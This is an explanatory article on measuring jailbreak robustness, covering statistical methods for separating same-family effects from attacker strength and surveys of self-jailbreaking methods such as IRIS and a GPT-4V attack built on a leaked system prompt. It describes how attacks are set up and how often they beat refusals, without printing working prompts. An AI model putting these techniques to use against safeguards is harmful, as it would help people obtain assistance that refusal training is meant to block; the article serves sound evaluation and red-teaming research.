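# Same-family attackers and self-jailbreaking in measurements of jailbreak robustness

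## Attackers, targets, judges and degrees of kinship between models

A jailbreak is a message, or a series of messages, that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers measure how well models resist jailbreaks. Because writing attacks by hand takes time and money, a second language model now does much of the attacking. The percentage of attacks that succeed depends on both models. The two are often related, meaning that they come from the same company, were built from the same base model, or are copies of each other. If kinship affects the percentage, tests with related and unrelated attackers will give different estimates of the same model's safety.

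### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or decline them. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for the safer of two answers. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this often leaves the model with a refusal mechanism, meaning that it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Developers may also add filters outside the model, so researchers have to specify whether a test targets the model alone or the whole system.

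*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, defines an attack in terms of two prompts. The first, P, is a request for something the model has learned to avoid. The attacker instead submits a modified version, P′, to try to get an answer that is on topic for P. The answer must be on topic for P because a model can comply with P′ without providing anything requested in P.

### The loop of an automated test

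An automated test has three roles. The attacker is the model that writes the messages, the target is the model whose resistance is being measured, and the judge is the model or classifier that decides whether an answer counts as a success. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 attacker-target pairs in a loop with these roles. The attacker receives instructions that describe the task and one harmful request, then writes a message to the target. The target answers without seeing the attacker's instructions. The judge scores the answer, and the attacker revises its approach using the earlier messages, answers and scores. The loop stops when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

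Attack budgets differ widely between studies. Panfilov and colleagues allowed up to 25 attempts per request. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to ten cycles, each with a planning step, a multi-turn conversation with the target and a debriefing.

Many studies use one judge to steer the attacker during the attack and a different one to decide whether the attack succeeded. Kritz and colleagues first let the attacker judge its own attempts and found that it counted too many failures as successes. The judge can also be related to the attacker or the target.

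Most capable attacker models have had refusal training, and many decline when asked to break another model. Panfilov and colleagues removed these refusals by fine-tuning the attackers before the test, which produces "unlocked" attackers. This requires access to the attacker's weights, the numbers that training produces.

### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the judge records a success within the allowed number of attempts. Suppose a test has M requests, and let s<sub>ij</sub> equal 1 if attempt j at request i succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a single attempt per request,

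$$\mathrm{ASR}_1=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_{i1}$$

With N attempts, one success among them is enough, so the best attempt counts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(s_{i1},\dots,s_{iN})$$

This is the best-of-N rate, and it can be far above the single-attempt rate. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 25 attempts would succeed at least once on 72% of requests. An attacker that learns from its failures can do better still. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave one attacker the same number of queries in two arrangements, as separate tries and as a sequence in which each try could build on the last. The sequence reached the higher ASR, and the gap grew with the number of queries. (They reserve "best-of-N" for the separate tries; Panfilov and colleagues use it for sequences as well.)

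Success rate is also defined in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of the same project, averages success over all individual attempts, which gives a much smaller number than the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator and attack budget.

They should also share a list of requests, and the usual choice is HarmBench. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Of the text behaviours, 200 are "standard" requests that need no accompanying document, 100 are copyright requests, and 100 refer to a supplied context. Mazeika and colleagues built the set because earlier studies had each measured success in their own way. Changing only the maximum length of the target's answer could change the measured ASR by up to 30%, so the researchers fixed it at 512 tokens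 (a token is a word or part of one).

Studies of kinship often use only part of HarmBench. Panfilov and colleagues' comparison and Kritz and colleagues' self-attack tests each used 50 behaviours. With 50 behaviours, an attack success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so results from a single pair of models cannot show a modest effect of kinship.

### Degrees of kinship

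Two models are most closely related when their weights are identical. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. If one attacked the other, it would be attacking a model with its own weights, though the extra filters on Fable 5.1 could still change the score.

Two models post-trained from the same pretraining run are almost as closely related. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made such pairs by putting each of 75 small base models through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the training examples. An unlocked attacker is similarly related to the model it came from. The two share a pretraining run but have had different post-training, so using one to attack the other is not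 quite a self-attack.

Models of different sizes in one release are a looser case of kinship. Llama 2, from Meta, came in versions of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A developer normally pretrains each size separately, so these models share data and methods but not a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues gave every model in their experiment the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated, prompt by prompt, how often two models failed to refuse. Models post-trained from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Models from separate runs on the same data, with the same safety training, correlated at only 0.811, not much above the 0.779 for runs on different data. The experiment compared models of equal size, with at most a billion parameters, so the result applies to the Llama 2 models only by analogy, but it suggests that shared training data is a weaker tie than one might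 expect.

It is harder to determine how closely successive generations of a model are related. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. An upgrade may reuse the older base model or start with a new pretraining run, and readers cannot tell which from the version number. Safety training can also change between generations. Panfilov and colleagues found the Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 much harder to break than their general ability would predict, while later Llama releases followed the same pattern as other developers' models.

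A model can also inherit from another through its training data alone. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material for Fable 5.1 and does not name those models. A same-family pair usually means an attacker and a target from one developer's model line that share data, training methods or a base model, while a cross-family pair comes from different lines. Because a model can be trained on the output of another company's models, an attacker from a rival developer may still be related to the target.

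### Why kinship might change the result

A family effect is a difference in attack success that is associated with kinship between attacker and target and remains after controlling for the attacker's general strength and the target's general vulnerability. There are three broad reasons to expect such an effect. Two predict a higher ASR for related models, and the third predicts a lower one.

Models that share training may also share weaknesses. If an attacker tends to write prompts that would work on itself, and related models fail on the same prompts, then it should jailbreak related models more often than unrelated ones, and this advantage should shrink as the relationship grows more distant. Chang and colleagues' correlations support the premise that related models fail on the same prompts, at least for models from one pretraining run. The other premise, that attackers tend to write prompts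 that would work on themselves, needs separate evidence.

It is doubtful that models from different generations of the same family share the same weaknesses. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) ran automated attacks against three Claude models and found that their weaknesses were largely different. A one-shot attack that used no feedback from the target succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker, which may explain some of the gap.

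Shared refusals should instead make an attacker less effective against targets from its own family. An attacker with refusal training may decline the job, or accept it and write prompts too cautious to work. Kritz and colleagues found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing even after it had agreed to take part. Refusal alone doesn't produce a family effect, because an attacker that refuses does badly against every target. The effect appears if the refusals overlap. When attacker and target have learned to treat the same topics as off limits, the attacker holds back on exactly the requests that the target refuses, while an attacker from another family, trained to refuse different requests, might continue. This explanation is also the easiest to test, because the penalty should disappear if the attacker is made to stop refusing.

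The remaining possibility is self-knowledge, meaning that a model may be able to predict which messages a copy of itself would accept and choose its attacks accordingly. This also predicts a higher ASR, chiefly for exact copies. The advantage should be clearest on the first attempts, before an unrelated attacker can learn the same information from the target's answers. A fixed list of prompts helps distinguish self-knowledge from shared weak points. Related models with shared weak points will fail on the same prompts, regardless of who wrote them, while a model with self-knowledge should also be able to predict which prompts would jailbreak it.

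The three can operate at once and in opposite directions. An attacker might therefore have a real advantage over its own copy but be less likely to use it, so its self-attack rate could look ordinary.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A single self-attack test can measure how often a model jailbreaks itself. This rate is useful to a developer, since anyone with access to the model could try the same thing, but it is not evidence of a family effect. Kritz and colleagues point out that a low rate could mean either that the target is robust or that the attacker is incapable. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the attacker might be able to jailbreak most models, or most attackers might be able to jailbreak the target.

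An evaluation needs at least one more attacker to show whether a model jailbreaks itself more often than an equally capable unrelated model would. Suppose a model succeeds against its own copy on 60% of requests. If an unrelated model of the same ability also succeeds on 60%, kinship has contributed nothing, although the developer still has a serious problem. If the unrelated model succeeds on 80%, the self-attack has made the target look safer than it is.

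A fair test of kinship compares a self-attack with an attack by an equally able, unrelated model, because ability also affects success. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its general ability, and that success against a given target dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. In a self-attack, the two are equally capable. A tester who compares that result with one from a much weaker, unrelated model will probably find that the self-attack succeeds more often, and may attribute to kinship what is only a difference in ability.

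### Who tests with relatives

Developers often use one of their own models to test another. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write the user's side of the multi-turn conversations that probe for harmful assistance. A harsher test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards uses a "helpful-only" attacker, a model without safeguards, which may call the target up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation when blocked. Anthropic does not specify which model that is. OpenAI trained a dedicated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play against a population of defenders. It used GPT-Red to attack its GPT-5-series models and to generate training material for GPT-5.6. Most of that work concerns prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through a web page or file, but the arrangement of attacker, target and judge is the same.

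Outside testers rarely have these options. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious actors can't use the skills it trained into the attacker. Nobody outside a company can unlock a model whose weights the company withholds, which is why Panfilov and colleagues used Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models only as targets. Kritz and colleagues turned commercial models into attackers through their public interfaces, but had to overcome the models' refusals. Anthropic invites some external evaluators to examine versions of its models that lack harmlessness training.

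The usual substitute is an open-weight model from another family. Franco attacked the Claude models with unlocked versions of Qwen, a Chinese model line whose weights anyone can download. In-house and outside figures for the same Claude model may therefore come from different kinds of attacker-target pair, and readers cannot tell which way to correct for this unless they know whether a same-family attacker raises or lowers the score. Changing the attacker within a family also complicates comparison. Franco replaced one Qwen model with a newer one between the tests of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and warns that each score therefore describes the attacker and target together, not the target alone. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the replacement mattered, but Franco has not done so.

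## Separating a family effect from a strong attacker or a weak target

An attack success rate describes an attacker and a target together, so a single rate cannot show how much kinship contributed to it. Researchers can separate the contributions if several attackers each face the same several targets. The simplest way is an additive model, in which a pair's score is the sum of a part for the attacker, a part for the target and, if the two are related, a part for kinship:

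$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}_{ij})=\mu+a_i+b_j+g\,s_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here i is the attacker, j is the target, and μ is the overall level. Attacker strength, a<sub>i</sub>, is how much better or worse than average attacker i does, regardless of target. Target weakness, b<sub>j</sub>, is how much more or less easily than average target j is broken, regardless of attacker. The term s<sub>ij</sub>, which no longer stands for the outcome of an attempt, is 1 for a same-family pair and 0 for a cross-family pair, so g is the family effect. It is positive if being in the same family helps the attacker and negative if it hinders. The error, ε<sub>ij</sub>, covers chance and anything peculiar to that pair, such as the attacker's usual approach happening to suit that target.

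A test with only one attacker cannot estimate g. *JailBound* (2026) takes all its attacks from a single Qwen model and tries them on other targets, some of them also from the Qwen family. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an average of 20.8% of requests. If they succeed more often against a Qwen target, the reason may be that it shares a family with the source model or that it is weak against every attacker.

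### Why the equation uses logits

The logit of a rate p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39, and 20% has −1.39. Adding effects in percentages is a problem because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. An attacker that beats its rivals by 30 points on a target they break 50% of the time cannot beat them by 30 points on a target they break 80% of the time. If effects were added in percentages, that shortfall would look like an effect of the particular pairing of attacker and target. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and equal steps in logits multiply the odds by the same factor, so the step from 50% to 80% is as large as the step from 80% to about 94%.

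Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have infinite logits. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of failures, as *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* does for eye-tracking data. A cell with 200 successes in 200 requests then has a logit of ln(200.5/0.5), or about 6.

The choice of scale can change the answer, because g is a statistical interaction and, according to *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*, an interaction exists only relative to the scale of measurement. Suppose that two related pairs succeed on 99% and 80% of requests and the two unrelated pairs on 90% and 95%. The related pairs then average three percentage points lower than the unrelated pairs, but 0.42 higher in logits. The two scales disagree most when success rates are near 0% or 100%, so a study with such rates should report g on both.

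### A worked example with two families

In this invented example, families A and B each supply one attacker and one target. The table gives the success rates, with logits in brackets.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 80% (1.386) | 60% (0.405) |
| Attacker B | 70% (0.847) | 40% (−0.405) |

The 80% cell pairs the stronger attacker with the weaker target, so its rate would be high even if the two models were not from the same family. Attacker A succeeds more often than attacker B against both targets, and target A breaks more often than target B under both attackers. The 80% rate looks like a family effect because it is higher than both attacker A's rate against target B and attacker B's rate against target A.

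We can use the other three cells to estimate how often attacker A would succeed against target A if there were no family effect. Against target B, changing from attacker B to attacker A raises the logit by 0.811. The same change should then raise the logit against target A from 0.847 to 1.658, which is a success rate of 84%. The actual rate is 80%, slightly lower than expected from the attacker's general strength and the target's general weakness.

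To estimate g, write the equation for each cell and take the difference of the differences. The overall level, the attacker terms and the target terms all cancel, and the family effect remains twice, once for each related pair:

$$(L_{AA}-L_{AB})-(L_{BA}-L_{BB})=2g$$

$$(1.386-0.405)-(0.847+0.405)=-0.272$$

So g is about −0.14, which multiplies the odds of success by 0.87. This lowers a 50% success rate by a little over three percentage points.

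With n independent requests, the sampling variance of a cell's logit is approximately 1/(np(1−p)). For n = 200, the four variances are 0.031, 0.021, 0.024 and 0.021, which add up to 0.097. The double difference therefore has a standard error of 0.31, and g has half that, about 0.16. The 95% interval for g runs from −0.44 to 0.17, so the data show no family effect in either direction, though they do not rule out a moderate penalty or a small advantage.

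Ecologists have the same problem when they move populations between sites to learn whether each does best at home. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) analyses such experiments using the same equation, with populations in place of attackers and sites in place of targets. It shows that comparing one population at home and away mixes the effect of local adaptation with the quality of the home site, while comparing locals with newcomers at one site mixes that effect with the quality of the population. In the example above, both comparisons give family A a home advantage and family B a home disadvantage. Averaged over the two families, either comparison again gives −0.14.

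The same problem arises when language models judge each other. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four model families judge one another's answers to test whether judges favour their own family. The obvious measure, a judge's support for its own family minus its support for the others, had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. On this measure, Qwen appeared heavily biased (0.160) and Yi, a weaker family, appeared unbiased (−0.004). When different judges were compared on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076. That one correction was enough because every judge had the same total support to hand out. Attackers differ in their overall success, so a jailbreak study must correct for attacker strength as well as target weakness.

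### Why more requests do not replace more families

The example has four rates and four unknowns: the overall level, the difference between the attackers, the difference between the targets, and g. The equation therefore fits perfectly, with no data left to estimate the quirks of individual pairs. If attacker A tends to use an approach that target A resists for reasons unrelated to their shared training, the 80% rate and g will both be lower. The standard error of 0.16 does not account for this possibility. The equation also gives both families the same g, so the four rates cannot show whether one family has an advantage and the other a penalty. Blanquart and colleagues advise against testing for local adaptation with only two populations because that leaves too few measurements to judge significance.

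Running more requests makes each cell more precise but leaves the quirks in place. Let σ be the standard deviation of the quirks, v the sampling variance of one cell's logit, and F the number of families, each with one attacker and one target. If every attacker faces every target and the cells are about equally precise, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(g)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+v}{F-1}}$$

Additional requests reduce only v. Suppose σ is 0.3 and a laboratory can run 20,000 attacks. With two families and 5,000 requests in each of four cells, the standard error is 0.30. Nearly all of that error comes from quirks, so the study would look very precise to anyone who counted only requests. With ten families and 200 requests in each of 100 cells, the same number of attacks gives a standard error of 0.11.

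Blanquart and colleagues also treat the population, not the individual, as the unit of replication. They tested their method on simulated data with eight populations in which local adaptation was present. The test that removed the effects of both population and site quality detected the adaptation 80% of the time, versus 68% for comparing locals with newcomers and 9% for comparing home with away.

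Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in leaderboards for AI agents. An agent's score depends on both the language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Most of the leaderboards' benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds, and some models did better with one than with another. Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Jailbreak tests that pair attackers with targets are open to the same problem, although these figures can't be applied to them.

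### Rates near 0% or 100%

When nearly every attack succeeds, related and unrelated pairs have similar success rates regardless of the size of g. Some current attacks reach that point. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reran 30 published attacks against ten models, and the strongest exceeded 90% on as many as eight of them. With 200 requests, the standard error is 0.14 logits for a cell at 50% and 0.71 for a cell at 99%. At 99%, one more success moves the logit by 0.7, five times the family effect in the worked example.

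Well-defended targets also make a family effect hard to measure, because few attacks succeed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the three Claude targets had success rates of 2.72%, 5.76% and 8.19% on the two kinds of attack that all three faced. At a 3% success rate, 200 requests yield six successes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) chose a weakly protected model as their main target partly because their statistics on shared failures become undefined when there are almost no failures.

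A tester can move rates towards the middle by changing the number of attempts or the difficulty of the requests, as long as every pair gets the same change. The result then applies only to that difficulty and number of attempts.

### Unequal budgets

Developers can query their own models far more cheaply than a competitor's, so related pairs may get more attempts. Suppose every attempt in every pair has a 10% chance of success. Five attempts would then jailbreak the target on 41% of requests and ten would on 65%, a difference of about one logit. If related pairs got ten attempts and the others got five, g would be about 1 even though being related had no effect on success.

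Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a much larger mismatch in a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate could succeed on any of 392 sampled answers per request, while the other had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a successful jailbreak.

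Two attacks can differ in strength even when they get the same number of attempts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a safeguard model held one automated attack to 3% success with 720 evaluations per request. Another attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, reached 19% with a thirtieth as many evaluations. A study of family effects therefore needs to use the same attack procedure, as well as the same number of attempts, for every attacker-target pair.

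### Settings tuned to one model

Most automated attacks have settings, such as the attacker's instructions or the number of rounds. Developers tend to tune these settings on whatever model is available. If that model belongs to the attacker's family, the attack will be better tuned for that related target than for unrelated ones.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much this could matter. They tested an attack that hides requests in a code, using 36 combinations of two numerical settings on 100 HarmBench requests. The combination that worked best on Mistral-7B succeeded on 81% of requests to that model, but on only 37% for a small Qwen model and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other combinations reached 52% on the Qwen model and 17% on Llama. Choosing the settings on Llama instead of Mistral therefore multiplies the odds of breaking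 Llama about twentyfold, without any change in how the models are related.

Maple and colleagues are mainly concerned that studies usually report only one setting. They compare that setting's success rate with the mean over all settings and with "union coverage", the share of requests for which the attack succeeds in at least one setting. Their second attack is PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites its prompt after seeing the target's answer. They use three versions of the attacker's instructions and up to three rounds, giving nine combinations.

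| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean of settings | Union of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Coded requests on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Coded requests on Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Coded requests on Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The success rate at the best setting overstates how well the attack typically works, by a factor of five or more for the coded requests. It also understates how many requests the attack can break in total, by 18 to 33 percentage points. Some of this second gap may come from the number of attempts, because three sets of instructions use three times as many as one, and repeating the best set would probably have broken some new requests too. Even so, two attacker-target pairs with the same best rate can differ in how many requests the attack can break in total,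 and a comparison based on one setting would miss such a family effect.

### Reused requests and the best of several attacks

The worked example assumed 200 fresh requests in each cell, but real studies nearly always send the same list to every pair, and some requests are much easier to get through than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked one model repeatedly, behind different safeguards, with the same 100 requests. Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in success on the logit scale. With no safeguard present, the correlation between two independent runs of the same attack in which requests succeeded was 0.62. Two pairs of models can therefore appear to share weaknesses because both were tested on the same easy requests.

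Reusing the list often helps in estimating g itself, because a request that is easy for everybody raises all four cells, and the double difference removes most of that effect. But if family members share a blind spot on a few topics in the list, requests on those topics will be easy only for relatives. These requests recur in every related cell, so a test that treats each attack as independent will understate the error. Analysts can address this by modelling individual outcomes with a term for the difficulty of each request, or by resampling whole requests with all their results. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, recommends models with such a term. It also distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, which is estimated with more uncertainty.

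Taking the best of several attacks for each pair introduces a different bias, because the highest of several noisy results is too high on average. The bias grows with the number of attacks. If five attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and a tester tries each on 50 separate requests, the best will score about 58% on average. Comparing that with a single attack on an unrelated target would produce an apparent family effect of about 0.33 logits from chance alone. In the red-team study of Claude models, the strongest attack differed between targets, and some attacks ran against only some of the targets. A fair comparison uses only attacks tried with every pair. To measure the best attack, the tester can choose it using half of the requests and score it on the other half.

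### A test plan

A better test would have each target face itself, a sibling from its own family, and several strangers of similar ability. Six families with two models each would give 144 pairs if every model attacked every model: 12 self-attacks, 12 sibling pairs and 120 cross-family pairs. The tester would then estimate two kinship effects where the original equation has one:

$$\mathrm{logit}(P_{ijk})=\mu+a_i+b_j+u_k+g_{\mathrm{self}}\,\mathrm{self}_{ij}+g_{\mathrm{sib}}\,\mathrm{sib}_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

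P<sub>ijk</sub> is the probability that attacker i breaks target j on request k, and u<sub>k</sub> is how easy the request is. The term self<sub>ij</sub> equals 1 when a model attacks itself, and sib<sub>ij</sub> equals 1 when it attacks a sibling. Self-knowledge should mostly raise g<sub>self</sub>, while weaknesses common to a family should raise both g<sub>self</sub> and the sibling coefficient. *Play Favorites* (2025) similarly uses separate terms for a judge's bias towards its own answers and its bias towards its relatives' answers.

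Matching on ability is necessary even though the equation already includes attacker strength. The capability gap is always zero in a self-attack, and success does not change linearly with the gap. An additive equation can account only for a linear relationship, so part of the nonlinearity would end up in g<sub>self</sub>. Attackers from other families with benchmark scores close to the target's also have a gap near zero. A laboratory that cannot run the full matrix can drop some cross-family pairs, but one attacker from another family per target is too few because, as Blanquart and colleagues note, an experimenter cannot estimate all the effects together with equal numbers of home and away combinations. Every attacker also has to face some targets from other families, or its strength cannot be distinguished from a family effect.

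Every attacker-target pair should have the same number of attempts, the same stopping rule and the same limit on answer length. The tester should fix the attack's settings in advance using separate requests, and should tune them either on models outside the study or equally on each target. A short pilot can show whether most success rates fall between about 20% and 80%. The tester should count refusals to attack separately from failed attacks.

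One judge should score all the answers, preferably one from a family outside the matrix, and people should check a sample from both related and unrelated pairs. A single judge can still make different errors on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case of two targets that both truly fail half the time. The judge is right on 80% of answers for each, but it undercounts failures on one and overcounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

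The tester should publish the whole matrix, with the outcome of every attempt on every request. Averages for "same family" and "different family" are not enough, because a single strong attacker or weak target can skew them. With the full records, other researchers can compare first attempts with later ones and drop each family in turn to see whether the estimate of g depends on it.

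## Methods in which a model writes the attack on itself

Published tests of self-attack methods cover only the diagonal of the matrix of attackers and targets, the cells in which a model attacks its own copy. Each of these cells combines attacker strength (a), target weakness (b) and the family effect (g), and testing more models against themselves does not separate the three. Separating them requires running the same procedure with a different model as the attacker. None of the five jailbreak methods described below, which date from 2023 to 2026, was published with such a comparison.

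In all five methods, someone outside the model sets up the task and passes along the model's output. Researchers also use "self-jailbreaking" for reasoning models that recognise a request as harmful and then override that judgment as they reason. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) studies this behaviour.

### One model family in all three roles

Researchers used models to attack themselves before these methods existed. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one base model, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, as both attacker and target. A hand-written dialogue prompt placed before each conversation made the target act as a chatbot, and a different prompt made the attacker write questions. The judge was also a version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies. The target had no refusal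 training, so the experiment measured how often questions drew offensive replies, not how often attacks overcame refusals.

Without feedback, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as the reward. The share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose above 40%, but the questions had converged on one theme, and 78% of them contained the same word.

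Perez and colleagues see value in using the target as its own attacker because they "expect a large overlap" between the target's problems and the problems the attacker can find. In their example, the attacker asked for the email address of a particular entity, and the target had memorised that address. They also warn that biases from the training data limit both the attacker and the judge. An attacker that rarely writes about a topic will rarely test it, and a judge with the same bias may miss the failures that do occur. To address this, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions and steered some of them towards chosen topics.

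The experiments only partly test these arguments. Perez and colleagues also found smaller attackers effective, so an attacker did not need the target's exact weights. The self-attack found things that human testers had missed. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in a data set of hostile conversations written by people. Measuring the expected overlap would require an equally capable attacker trained on different data.

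### An attacker that had read the target's instructions

The first of the five jailbreak methods targeted GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI had trained it not to name real people in photographs. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) first got the model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider places before each conversation. They then had GPT-4V act as the attacker, analysing this text for weaknesses and writing a jailbreak prompt. If the target refused, the attacker received its reply and made a second and final attempt.

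Wu and colleagues report that about 39% of runs succeeded within two iterations, but elsewhere they give 12% for one iteration and 27% for two. Since 12 and 27 add up to 39, the 27% may be the share of runs that first succeeded on the second iteration. These figures measure how often the attacker found a working prompt, not an ASR over a list of requests. On 100 photographs of celebrities, the resulting English prompts led GPT-4V to name someone 59% of the time, and the name was correct 52% of the time. The rate was 5% in Chinese and zero in Thai. After people edited the English prompts by hand, it reached 99%. A standard hand-written attack scored zero in all three languages.

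Wu and colleagues justify self-attack partly by saying that a model understands its own safety training better than that of other models. Their ablation suggests instead that the attack worked because the attacker had the target's leaked system prompt. Without that text, the attacker found no working jailbreak prompt within two iterations, even though it was still the same model as the target. The leaked text was therefore essential, and an attacker from any family could have read it. Wu and colleagues tried no other attacker, so their result shows that self-attack was possible on GPT-4V, but it does not show that using the same model helped.

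### A model that revises its own refused requests

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) describes IRIS, a method that needs no leaked text. The attacker sees the target's refusal, explains it and rewrites the request, then uses the target's next reply as feedback. After at most four rounds, the target revises its own answer in response to a final query. The process takes at most 13 queries.

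Ramesh and colleagues tested IRIS on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, and had a person judge the answers. IRIS succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4, using an average of 6.7 queries, and on 92% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, using an average of 5.3. Running it twice independently on each request raised these rates to 100% and 98%. On a second list of 100 requests, IRIS succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 Turbo and 95% with GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates are now of historical interest.

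The same procedure gave much more varied results on Meta's Llama models: 18% for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Llama 3 70B, 62% for Llama 3.1 8B and 94% for Llama 3.1 70B. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the rise to the better models' ability to follow the method's instructions. That is plausible, but each model attacked itself, so the target changed along with the attacker. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was higher than for the much larger Llama 3 70B, which could mean it was a better attacker, an easier target or both.

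Of the five papers, the one by Ramesh and colleagues has the closest thing to a control. They took the finished prompts from one GPT model and sent them to other models, followed by the final query. The table's rows show which model wrote the prompts.

| Prompts from | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 76% | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 98% | 72% | 94% |

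Each GPT model's prompts worked better on the model that wrote them than on the other GPT model, which the paper presents as a "self-jailbreak effect". If we treat the first two columns as a two-by-two matrix of attackers and targets, the double difference g is about 1.7 logits, with a standard error of about 0.5, which would be a very large advantage for self-attack.

However, the calculation measures how well finished prompts transfer to another model, not whether a model is better at attacking itself. IRIS revised each prompt until its target stopped refusing, so the prompts were already fitted to that target. Prompts from an unrelated attacker would have been fitted in the same way, and would probably also have lost some of their success on a new model. To measure the effect of the attacker, Ramesh and colleagues would have had to rerun the whole loop with GPT-4 Turbo rewriting requests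 in response to GPT-4's refusals, and again with the roles reversed.

The Claude columns show no sign that prompts transfer better within a family. Prompts from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which belong to the same family, worked about as well on Claude 3 Opus as on the other GPT model, and better on Claude 3 Sonnet. They did better on Sonnet partly because the final query succeeded there 60% to 84% of the time even when it followed text that contained no successful attack. The same test never succeeded on Opus, so the 72% and 80% success rates there depended on material from the GPT models.

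Ramesh and colleagues used transferred attacks on the Claude models because those models had been robust to the rewriting stage in preliminary tests. For Claude 3, then, an attack from another model family worked where a self-attack apparently did not. The paper gives no success rate for the self-attack and does not make clear whether the Claude models refused to rewrite the requests or resisted the rewritten versions. If they refused, the attacker's own refusals weakened the self-attack.

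### Why IRIS beat earlier attacks

Ramesh and colleagues compare IRIS with PAIR and with TAP, an extension of PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4 | Average queries | Success on GPT-4 Turbo | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 98% | 6.7 | 92% | 5.3 |
| TAP | 74% | 28.8 | 76% | 22.5 |
| PAIR | 60% | 39.6 | 44% | 47.1 |

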